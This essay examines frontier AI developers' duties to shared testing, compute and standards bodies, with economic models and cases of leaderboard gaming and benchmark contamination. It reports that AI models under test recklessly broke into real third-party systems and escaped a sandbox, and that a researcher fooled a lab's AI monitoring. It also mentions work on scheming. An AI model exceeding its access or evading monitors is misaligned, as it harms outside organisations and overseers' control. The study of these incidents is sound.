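# What AI developers owe to shared evaluation, compute and standards institutions

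## What the shared institutions are and how AI developers depend on them

AI developers are companies that train AI models. Those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. They compete with one another, but they also rely on shared institutions, which are lasting bodies or arrangements that many parties depend on and no developer provides alone. Some of these institutions test models, some give outside researchers time on large computers, and some write the technical standards that a customer or regulator can use to judge a product. The standards organisations are mostly old. Most of the testing bodies date from 2022 or later, and they are all tiny compared with the companies they examine.

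### Testing bodies

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it publishes general research on measurement and assessments of particular companies. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

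Its work can be quite hands-on. In one project that METR (2026) describes, a researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. (The researcher's own notes and brainstorming would have given the game away almost at once, had anyone been monitoring those too, so METR thinks a current model would find the trick very hard.)

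Apollo Research does related work, with a focus on scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It says it has run evaluations for all the major labs. Its finances look different from METR's. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing market demand for its evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026) and set up a separate team to build safety products.

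Governments run testing bodies too. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year in public money and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and gives away much of the software it uses for this. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

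Public benchmarks are also shared institutions in this sense, although they are not organisations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare models, and somebody has to write it, check it and replace it when models get too good at it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that maintains several benchmarks, depends mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single gift of $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

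### Computing facilities

Training a model or studying its internal workings requires specialised chips in quantities that few universities can afford. Public computing facilities give researchers access to these chips, usually by application and often free of charge. The British government funds the AI Research Resource, which includes supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, with contributions from other agencies and from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union and its member states fund EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers and has opened "AI factories" for startups and academics.

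Shared compute facilities produce research, open tools and people who know how to work with large models. A frontier developer does not need the machines themselves, since it has far more of its own.

### Standards bodies

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do or measure something. ISO and IEC, two international organisations whose members are national standards bodies, have a joint committee on AI. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts, write the standards meant to accompany the EU's AI Act. Membership fees and document sales cover part of the cost of this work, and the employers of the experts who draft the standards cover much of the rest.

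The main public body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federally funded agency that specialises in measurement and houses the American testing centre. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

The Frontier Model Forum differs in that the companies whose conduct it discusses also run it. Its board consists of staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its operating revenue as $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to assess and contain dangerous capabilities. In March 2025 it also arranged an agreement under which member firms tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.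 Some of what it produces is open to anybody and some is for members only, which matters a good deal to who ought to pay.

Some institutions do the work of more than one of the three kinds. The British institute tests models, awards research grants and has priority access to public supercomputers. The Forum manages a $12 million fund that pays other people to build tests, with money from four developers and several philanthropists.

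### What a developer gets from them

A developer can test its own model, and usually knows more about it than any outsider does, but it has trouble getting others to believe the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers all need some way to check that promised safeguards exist, and are right to distrust companies' assessments of themselves. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some of the relevant details would help attackers or competitors, and most readers could not interpret them.

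Developers have started to give the same reason themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish all the relevant information, and so has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. (People call this arrangement an embedded evaluator. Apollo Research announced a pilot of the same sort with OpenAI in November 2026, with six evaluators over four months.)

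A developer can buy chips outright, but if it owned its evaluator, the evaluator's judgment would have no credibility. The developer needs an evaluator it does not control, whose judgment is valuable because of a reputation built over many years and with many clients.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an assessment can depend on the evaluator's reputation. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers have to trust METR on the rest, and they will do so only if it has a reputation for honesty.

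This reliance is starting to become a legal requirement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois law of July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. A California law of September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official state designation but does not require developers to hire them. Once audits are compulsory, a shortage of competent auditors will affect developers as well as the public.

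Developers also hire researchers who gained their skills on public machines or at an evaluator, a benefit that is hard to quantify. The institutions hire from developers too. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

AI developers depend on shared institutions for common measures and protocols. If two companies each announce that their model poses a low biological risk, the statements mean little until both have used the same test. One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. The nonprofit SecureBio developed it with a grant from the fund that the Frontier Model Forum now manages. No developer had to create the test alone, and a company's score is more informative because its rivals can report theirs too.

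### Absence, incompetence and capture

A shared institution may be missing because nobody has set it up, or effectively missing because it has stopped doing its job. The American testing centre is close to the second case. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun to ask why. OpenAI was among those asking for more money and support for it. Similarly, officials finalised the US government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it. These failures harm customers and other governments, which must make decisions without the information they need. They also harm a careful developer, which cannot show that it is more careful than a rival making the same promises.

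An incompetent institution means well but gets the answer wrong because it lacks skill, money or a sound method. The British institute warned, in a briefing covered by MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, because results depend on how much computing power the tester uses. Method is a problem even for well-funded testers, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. An error that makes a dangerous model look safe hurts users and bystanders, while one that makes a safe model look dangerous hurts the developer. Either error also reduces trust in other evaluators, including those that did nothing wrong.

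An institution is captured when it serves the parties it is meant to check. Kalkar and colleagues think independent evaluation is vulnerable to capture because frontier companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what is made public. They see early signs in the popularity of embedded evaluators, which in their view makes it normal to evaluate on the company's terms. They are warning about incentives and do not show that any particular evaluator has skewed a result.

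Governments can capture an institution too. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the American centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that its findings will be softened to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it prominence and funds. Nobody in the story points to an altered finding, so for now the fear is about what the arrangement might lead to.

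Capture is probably the worst of these failures for the public, because a captured tester gives people a reason to relax, while people who know that no test exists can stay on their guard. The developer that captured the tester benefits for a while, but its honest competitors are harmed because their good results can no longer be told apart from everyone else's.

### The testing incidents of 2026

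Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models, while being tested, gained unauthorised access to third parties' real computer systems. An outside partner had built all of the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names the partner as Irregular and describes the exercises as simulated break-ins at made-up companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and they attacked real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

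The earliest incident dates from January 2026 and went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. The discovery therefore depended on a rival's willingness to publish an embarrassing report. Such reports are also a kind of shared resource, though an informal one.

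Irregular is a contractor rather than a public institution like NIST, but a testing arrangement that several developers use still counts as shared here, because one fault in it can spread to all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes this view, treating the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. It also recalls the outlet's earlier reporting of three breaches at three labs with one vendor.

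That reading is a bit too kind to the models. In July Anthropic also described the incidents as mainly operational failures. In September, after a closer look, it withdrew part of that judgement because it found that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended, but the models' own conduct caused the damage once the misconfiguration let them out. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in how it looks. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

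Incidents also happen in tests run by public institutions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK institute reported on August 4, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model was deliberately given internet access for that test.

Anthropic wrote that the misconfiguration arose from a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, that neither knew of it, and that checks on either side could have caught it. Anthropic also said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to run repairs, but it does not establish what obligations each party had to the other.

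### Four questions

It helps to split that last matter up, because people who argue about it are often answering different questions.

Anthropic surely owes something to the organisations its models broke into, but that does not mean it owes anything to testing institutions, or to a public evaluator it has never hired. A sceptic can say that a developer that pays its invoices, obeys the law and compensates its victims owes nothing more.

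AI developers might owe something to shared institutions for several reasons. A developer may have damaged something others rely on, benefited from work it did not pay for, or created the risk that makes testing necessary. Or everyone may have a duty to support just institutions, whatever they have done or received. The reason matters because a developer that has never used a public benchmark owes nothing for benefiting from one, but could still owe something for the risk its models create.

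Who owes a duty depends on whether it is general or special. A general duty binds every agent, while a special duty binds an agent because of something it did, promised or received, or because of something only it can do. A startup that adapts someone else's model and a company that trains the most capable model in the world might have the same general duties but completely different special ones.

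The question of how much a developer owes covers the form of the contribution as well as its size, since a developer can give money, access, staff time or restraint. A developer can have a strong reason to contribute and still owe only a little. It may also have some choice in how it contributes. For example, a company with a real duty to support independent testing might still decide which evaluator to help, and when.

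## Who benefits from a shared institution, and why too little of it gets paid for

The Frontier Model Forum publishes some reports openly and shares some warnings only with its members. Economists use this distinction to classify goods. It affects who benefits from a shared institution and whether anyone has a selfish reason to pay for it.

### Public goods and club goods

A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep people from using it. A bowl of rice, for example, is both. Public goods are neither rivalrous nor excludable. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* is national defence, which protects every resident whether or not they pay. A club good, such as a film in a half-empty cinema, is excludable but not rivalrous.

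A published test result is close to a pure public good, and a warning that circulates only among member firms is a club good. Time on a supercomputer is a private good in the economist's sense, even when a government gives it away, because two researchers can't use the same chip for the same hour and the facility can turn applicants down. What the researchers discover becomes a public good if they publish it. (The encyclopedia makes a similar point about steam engines: particular engines have owners, but the idea of one is available to everybody.)

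These categories can change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts used to be public goods because nobody could stop people from tuning in, but now broadcasters can. Similarly, an evaluator could sell its reports to subscribers, as standards bodies already sell their documents. Charging brings in money but excludes some people who would have benefited, even though serving them would have cost almost nothing.

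The economist James Buchanan thought that most interesting goods lie between the private and public extremes. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) asks how many people should share such a good, using a swimming pool as the example. Each new member lowers everybody's dues but makes the pool more crowded. The best number of members is where the harm from one more person's crowding equals the saving from that person's dues. That number and the best size of pool depend on each other, so Buchanan solved for both at once (Essential Scholars, 2023). A pure public good doesn't get crowded, and another member might contribute something, so any club of limited size is too small for it.

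A computing facility is much like the pool. More users can justify a bigger machine, until the queue gets so long that they would prefer a smaller club. When the Forum shares warnings, a new member brings money and warnings of its own but is also one more place from which a secret could leak. Any number of developers can use a published safety test without causing queues or leaks. Buchanan's theory covers only people who join for the costs and benefits of the good itself, so it explains little about a company that joins a standards body mainly to be seen there.

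### How much testing is enough

Suppose three developers could share a testing institute. It is worth $50 million a year to developer A, the largest, $20 million to B and $10 million to C. It is worth another $200 million a year to the public, because it catches some dangerous models before they do harm. The developers therefore get $80 million of the $280 million total benefit.

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should provide. Someone buying a private good can keep buying until one more unit is worth only its price. With a public good everybody gets the same amount, and one more unit benefits them all together, so their benefits have to be added up. The right amount is the one at which

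MB(A) + MB(B) + MB(C) + MB(public) = MC

where MB, the marginal benefit, is what one more unit is worth to each party in money, and MC, the marginal cost, is what that unit costs. While the left side is larger, the society should provide more.

Suppose the institute could run one more round of tests at a cost of 6, and the round would be worth 5 to A, 2 to B, 1 to C and 20 to the public. The benefits add up to 28, so the institute should run it, and should keep adding rounds until the combined benefit of the next one falls to 6. But A would refuse to pay for even this round if it considered only its own benefit of 5. Economists call this under-provision. The institute may well exist, but it does less than the combined benefits would justify.

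Samuelson's condition determines how much of the good to provide, but not who pays for it. Buchanan pointed out that the condition can hold even if some people pay more for the last unit than it is worth to them and others pay less. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea of club goods, describes the two economists' disagreement over this. Samuelson divided the cost according to a judgement about how well off different people ought to be. Buchanan objected that this would be the judgement of whichever economist or planner made it, and wanted each person to pay what the good was worth to them.

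That would require knowing what it is worth to them. Samuelson thought people would send "false signals" about this. If the dues depend on stated benefits, C will put its benefit at 2 instead of 10. Buchanan also doubted that an outsider could work out the true figures, because he thought people's valuations take shape only when they face the choice. We know the numbers in the example only because we invented them. Nobody has comparable numbers for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a company that expects a bill has little reason to supply them.

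### When one developer pays, and when none does

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that members of a large group generally won't pay for something that would benefit the group, because each person's contribution is too small to make a noticeable difference and each gets the benefit either way. His best evidence was taxation. States can appeal to patriotism, ideology and the obvious usefulness of law and order, yet no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself on voluntary contributions alone.

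The public in the example is this kind of group. A benefit of $200 million spread over 50 million people comes to $4 each, and hardly anyone will organise a campaign over $4. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Small groups are different, because one member may have enough at stake to pay the whole bill. Olson expresses this as F > C/V, where F is the member's share of the group's gain, C is the total cost and V is the group's total gain. Among the three developers, A gets 50 of the 80, so its F is 0.625. If the institute costs 40, C/V is 0.5 and A will pay. If it costs 60, C/V is 0.75 and A won't. (This is just another way of asking whether A's own 50 exceeds the cost.)

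| Yearly cost | A, paying alone | The three developers, paying together | Everyone, paying together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | gains 10 | gain 40 | gain 240 |
| 60 | loses 10 | gain 20 | gain 220 |
| 100 | loses 50 | lose 20 | gain 180 |

If the institute costs 40, A pays for it and comes out 10 ahead, while B gets its 20 and C its 10 without paying. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. A could threaten to close the institute unless the others contribute, but B and C know that A would lose 10 a year by doing so. Olson expected bargaining to change little because the large member has so much to lose.

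If the institute costs 60, no developer will pay for it alone, although all three would gain by sharing the cost. Dividing it in proportion to their benefits gives 37.5 for A, 15 for B and 7.5 for C, and each keeps a quarter of its benefit as a net gain. Proportional shares also help when the group decides how large the institute should be. Olson showed that voluntary contributors will reach the best amount for the group only if they split the cost of each extra unit in proportion to what they gain from it. Anyone whose share of the cost is larger than their share of the benefit will want to stop expanding the institute too soon.

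The deal could still fall through. C may notice that the institute is worth 70 to A and B together, so they could cover the 60 without C. B is in a weaker position, because A and C would only break even without B. If C holds out while A and B wait for it to give in, nobody pays and the institute never opens. This would be a free rider problem without free riders, since nobody would have provided the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes this outcome from free riding proper, in which some people pay and others enjoy the result.

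If the institute costs 100, the developers are right, in their own interests, to refuse to pay for it, since the institute is worth only 80 to them. Agreeing among themselves wouldn't help. The institute is still well worth having, but most of the benefit goes to the public, so someone, usually a government, has to pay on the public's behalf.

Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later tested the idea on military alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) describes two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Once Big Atlantis has bought the defence it wants for itself, Little Atlantis has more protection than it would have bought and spends nothing. NATO's figures for 1964 fit this loosely. The United States, by far the largest economy, spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7 per cent. But Portugal had the second-smallest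 economy and spent 7.7 per cent, a higher share than any other member except the United States.

The theory allows for some of these exceptions. A country that pays for a lot of defence has less left for other things, so it becomes more reluctant to buy more. An ally that gets its defence free is better off and may spend some of the saving on defence. In an emergency, allies may not cut back at all, as when Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American strength grew. So B and C might contribute something, especially after a serious enough incident.

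Buchanan was more hopeful than Olson about small groups. According to Marciano, he thought people in them adjust to what the others do, and sometimes follow the rule they would like everyone to follow. There are few frontier developers, so they might manage this, and they already cooperate to some extent through the Forum. But the Forum's budget is tiny for companies of their size. That is roughly what Olson's theory predicts, though proving under-provision would require knowing what another million dollars of work would have been worth.

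### Who gains from the real institutions

"The developers" and "the public" are crude categories. Established developers gain credibility and trained staff from shared institutions, but their interest in them is complicated by competition with one another. Olson observed that firms in a market want fewer rivals, while groups that supply a common good outside the market usually want more members to share the cost. A large developer on a standards committee has both motives. It can want a good standard that everyone adopts, but also one with so much paperwork that a small competitor gives up.

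New entrants could gain more from shared institutions, relative to their size, than incumbents do. An unknown company can run its model on a respected public benchmark and get a credible result to show customers, which a test of its own could never provide. A startup may also need public computing resources, which an incumbent doesn't. But an audit or certificate may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and the small company has fewer sales to cover it. Olson warned that a public good for one group can harm the rest of society, and gave the example of a tariff, which helps an industry at its customers' expense. If a standard keeps useful competitors out, the losses to those competitors and their customers have to be subtracted in Samuelson's sum.

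Business customers need to know whether a product will work for them and what could go wrong. Kalkar and colleagues add insurers, which need evidence to write policies for AI liability, and courts, which may need it to decide who is at fault. Most people never see a test report, but they benefit when someone else acts on one, for instance when a developer delays a release or a school declines to buy a product.

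Other countries benefit as well, since a ministry in Kenya or a developer in California can use the free testing software that British taxpayers paid for. The British institute has a far larger budget than the American centre, even though the United States has a larger economy and most of the leading developers. This doesn't fit a simple reading of Olson and Zeckhauser, in which the larger country would pay for most of the work. But in their theory the "large" member is the one that values the good most, and the British government may value testing more. It may also be buying influence over how other countries regulate AI, which is not a public good.

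### Whose questions get answered

Whoever pays for the institute will want it to run the tests they find useful, so underfunding can affect the kind of testing as well as the amount. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to get a test built: a government can build it, work with a contractor or give a grant to an outside group, or an AI company can build it. Each gives a different party a say in what the test measures.

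Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation in the United States is being built around the questions that frontier developers ask. They think people have confused whose models get examined with whose decisions the results should inform. Illinois's yearly audits will cover catastrophic risks, as would the evaluations in two federal proposals from summer 2026. They also cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. Most everyday harm from AI is far below that level.

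They think this neglects people who use AI that somebody else built. In one survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation. A school that buys an AI tutor wants to know whether it teaches children well, and learning that the underlying model is no help with bioweapons doesn't answer that.

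Customers often can't find out for themselves because the developer has the information they need. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it completely or on time, and this weakened later audits.

Their description of the trend is broadly right, though their own list of laws contains an exception, Connecticut's pilot programme, which will assess AI systems in use against risk standards that the state sets. Their view of where the money should go is also not neutral, since two of them organise an initiative that tests AI in real-world conditions.

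Economics partly supports the focus on catastrophe. A pandemic or large cyberattack would hurt millions of people who never bought anything from the developer, so nearly all the benefit of preventing one goes to people who won't pay for the testing. An employer that checks its own hiring software keeps much of the benefit, so it can reasonably be expected to pay for the check.

Employers, not job applicants, buy hiring software, and they may not care much about a fault that hurts only the applicants. A good method for testing AI tutors would also be useful to thousands of schools, none of which has enough reason to develop it alone. So there is probably too little evaluation for users. That doesn't mean there is too much testing for catastrophic risks, since both kinds can be underfunded at once.

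### From a shortfall to a duty

Nothing so far shows that A, B or C ought to pay for anything. Olson admitted in a footnote that the moral overtones of "exploitation" were unfortunate, because no general moral conclusion can follow from a purely logical analysis. Olson and Zeckhauser used shares proportional to benefit as a standard of comparison, but said they did not advocate taxing people on that basis. Buchanan went further and said that even an undeniable public need does not prove that anyone must act to meet it.

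An argument that developers have a duty to pay could start from two economic premises, that the institute is worth more than it costs and that it will be too small unless developers pay more than is in their own interest. The argument also needs a premise about why developers are responsible for fixing this shortfall. A sceptic can accept both economic premises and reply that the government should raise the money through taxes, which is roughly what Samuelson recommended for public goods in general. The sceptic can also point out that many worthwhile projects lack money, and that a company does not owe money to every one of them.

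An arrangement can be efficient without being fair. Suppose the institute costs 40, A pays all of it, and no extra testing would be worth its cost. The amount of testing is then efficient, but B and C still get 30 a year between them from an institute that A alone supports. Many people would say they are taking advantage of A. That charge depends on a principle of fair play, which needs its own defence. If the institute costs 60 and no one has opened it, C isn't benefiting from anyone else's contribution, so a complaint about its refusal to pay would need a different basis.

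When the cost is divided by benefit, each share also depends heavily on who counts as a beneficiary. If only the developers count, A's share of the 60 is 37.5. If the public counts too, A's share falls to about 10.7, B's to 4.3 and C's to 2.1, and the public owes the remaining 42.9. It seems odd to charge the public most of the cost of checking products that might harm it. Kalkar and colleagues think the companies should pay instead of end users, because the companies introduce the risks and profit from the products. The first reason would apply even to a developer that gained nothing from the testing.

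## The duty not to damage an institution that others rely on

A developer could reject every argument for helping to fund a testing institute and still accept that it shouldn't sabotage one. Similarly, people who never donate to a library still may not tear pages out of its books. This is the least disputed duty a developer might have, because it asks only for restraint. The argument for it goes like this:

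1. Other people rely on the institution.
2. Making the institution worse at its job harms them.
3. A developer may not harm people for its own gain unless something justifies the harm.
4. The gain from damaging a shared institution does not justify the harm.
5. So a developer may not damage a shared institution.

### Reliance, harm and gain

People rely on the best-known tests. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). A company that puts its ranking in a launch announcement is asking people to rely on the leaderboard, so it can't fairly claim that it never asked them to. That defence is stronger for a test that experts have already given up on. Epoch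 AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels that coding benchmark "Flawed", so one more inflated score on it would mislead fewer people.

The harm from a single inflated score is usually small. A customer buys a slightly worse chatbot, or a rival loses a sale. The harm is much larger when many developers inflate their scores and nobody can trust the accurate ones. Each developer can truthfully say that its own score made little difference, but we don't usually accept that excuse from a factory that dumps waste into a river alongside a hundred others.

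Some actions weaken an institution without damaging it in this sense. An accurate report of a benchmark's faults reduces trust in it, but the people who relied on it are better off knowing. A developer that stops donating to an evaluator leaves it poorer, but this is a failure to help rather than damage, unless the developer had promised the money.

The problem with the argument is its premises about gain. A developer that releases a better model for profit can put a rival out of business, and hardly anyone thinks that is wrong. So we need a way to distinguish harms that are acceptable in competition from those that aren't.

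### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* that the basic principles of corporate responsibility are already implicit in the norms that structure competition. On this view, society lets firms pursue profit at one another's expense because competition in an ideal market leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. A firm in such a market can get ahead only by offering something better or cheaper.

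Pursuing profit is useful only under certain conditions, such as buyers knowing what they are buying and firms bearing the costs they cause. When a condition fails, a firm can make money without doing anything useful, perhaps by hiding a defect or dumping its waste on the neighbours. The reason for allowing the pursuit of profit doesn't cover that kind of profit, so Heath thinks firms should forgo it even where it is legal.

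Benchmarks exist largely because buyers can't tell how good a model is by looking at it. Competition is meant to let developers win customers from rivals by building better models. A developer that wins them by inflating its score instead profits from buyers' ignorance and spoils one of the few remedies for it. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the developer owes anyone gratitude.

Steinberg (2017) argues in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that Heath's rules don't apply to the markets we have, because they come from a model of perfect competition. Economists have known since the 1950s that when one condition of an ideal market is missing, satisfying another can make the outcome worse. Suppose four developers all inflate their scores by the same amount. The ranking is still correct. If one stops, its model drops below others that are no better,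 and the ranking becomes wrong. This is a problem for Heath's theory but a smaller one for the duty, because developers don't all inflate their scores equally, and the honest one can publish its method so that readers can allow for the difference.

Another criticism is that efficiency is the wrong foundation. Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach*, accept that satisfying consumers' preferences is good but deny that Pareto efficiency is the implicit morality of the market. An efficient outcome can also be terrible for some people, since it may be impossible to help them without making somebody else slightly worse off. *What's the Point of Efficiency* proposes to repair the approach while keeping its contractualist idea that rules should be ones everyone could agree to.

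Heath's theory adds little in the case of an inflated score, because an ordinary rule against deceiving people already forbids it, but the theory is more useful in cases where nobody lies.

### Publishing the best of many scores

The most detailed study of leaderboard gaming is *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). They combined records of 2 million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. They found no private versions from academic labs.

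Suppose luck in the voting makes a model's measured score vary around its true value with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 10 tries will be about 1.5σ too high, the best of 20 about 1.9σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ. A developer that tests more versions will therefore look better even if all the versions are equally good.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. On the usual chess-style scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

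P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a model's score. A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52 per cent of the time, and a lead of 38 points about 55 per cent. These are small differences in quality, but they can move a model several places.

The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were consistent with each other. It also maintains that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. By LMArena's own analysis, 50 private tests add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new users vote.

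The two sides mostly disagree about σ. LMArena's figure implies a σ of about 5 points. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, 20 versions added about 50 points, which implies a σ of about 27. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for only 10 versions, and the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena is right that the simulation assumed its spread instead of measuring it, and that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. But fresh votes don't remove a version's real advantage with Arena voters, who might like a chatty style that doesn't help people at work.

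Access to the votes and prompts is a further advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

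Singh and most of the other lead researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they didn't tell the operators that their two entries were identical. Because this disguised experiment used up some volunteers' votes, they limited it to two copies. Given that limit, and since they published what they found, the experiment seems fair.

Meta's testing of 27 versions was within the leaderboard operators' rules, as the operators describe them, and trying out candidates before a release is ordinary engineering. But it would be wrong to present the winning score as if it came from a single try, or from the model that customers get. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted in an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used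 different models for different benchmarks, which was dishonest whatever the leaderboard's rules allowed.

LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule requiring every submitted score to be published permanently. Either rule would help, but a developer can disclose how many versions it tried without waiting for one.

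### Leaked tests and abandoned benchmarks

A fixed benchmark can also fail because its questions end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for contamination in four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model then wrote out that whole question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

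Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with a typo from the original. It also reproduced 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
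|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment for leaked questions, ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those questions anyway, and it doesn't show whether anyone at Baidu leaked them on purpose. But two of the four models lost less than two points, so a developer can evidently avoid most of the problem.

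Sometimes contamination needs no misconduct at all. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that come from public software projects, and developers train on public software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The three models that OpenAI probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce the official solution or exact details of the wording for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. (That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole benchmark, since the audit picked the suspicious ones.)

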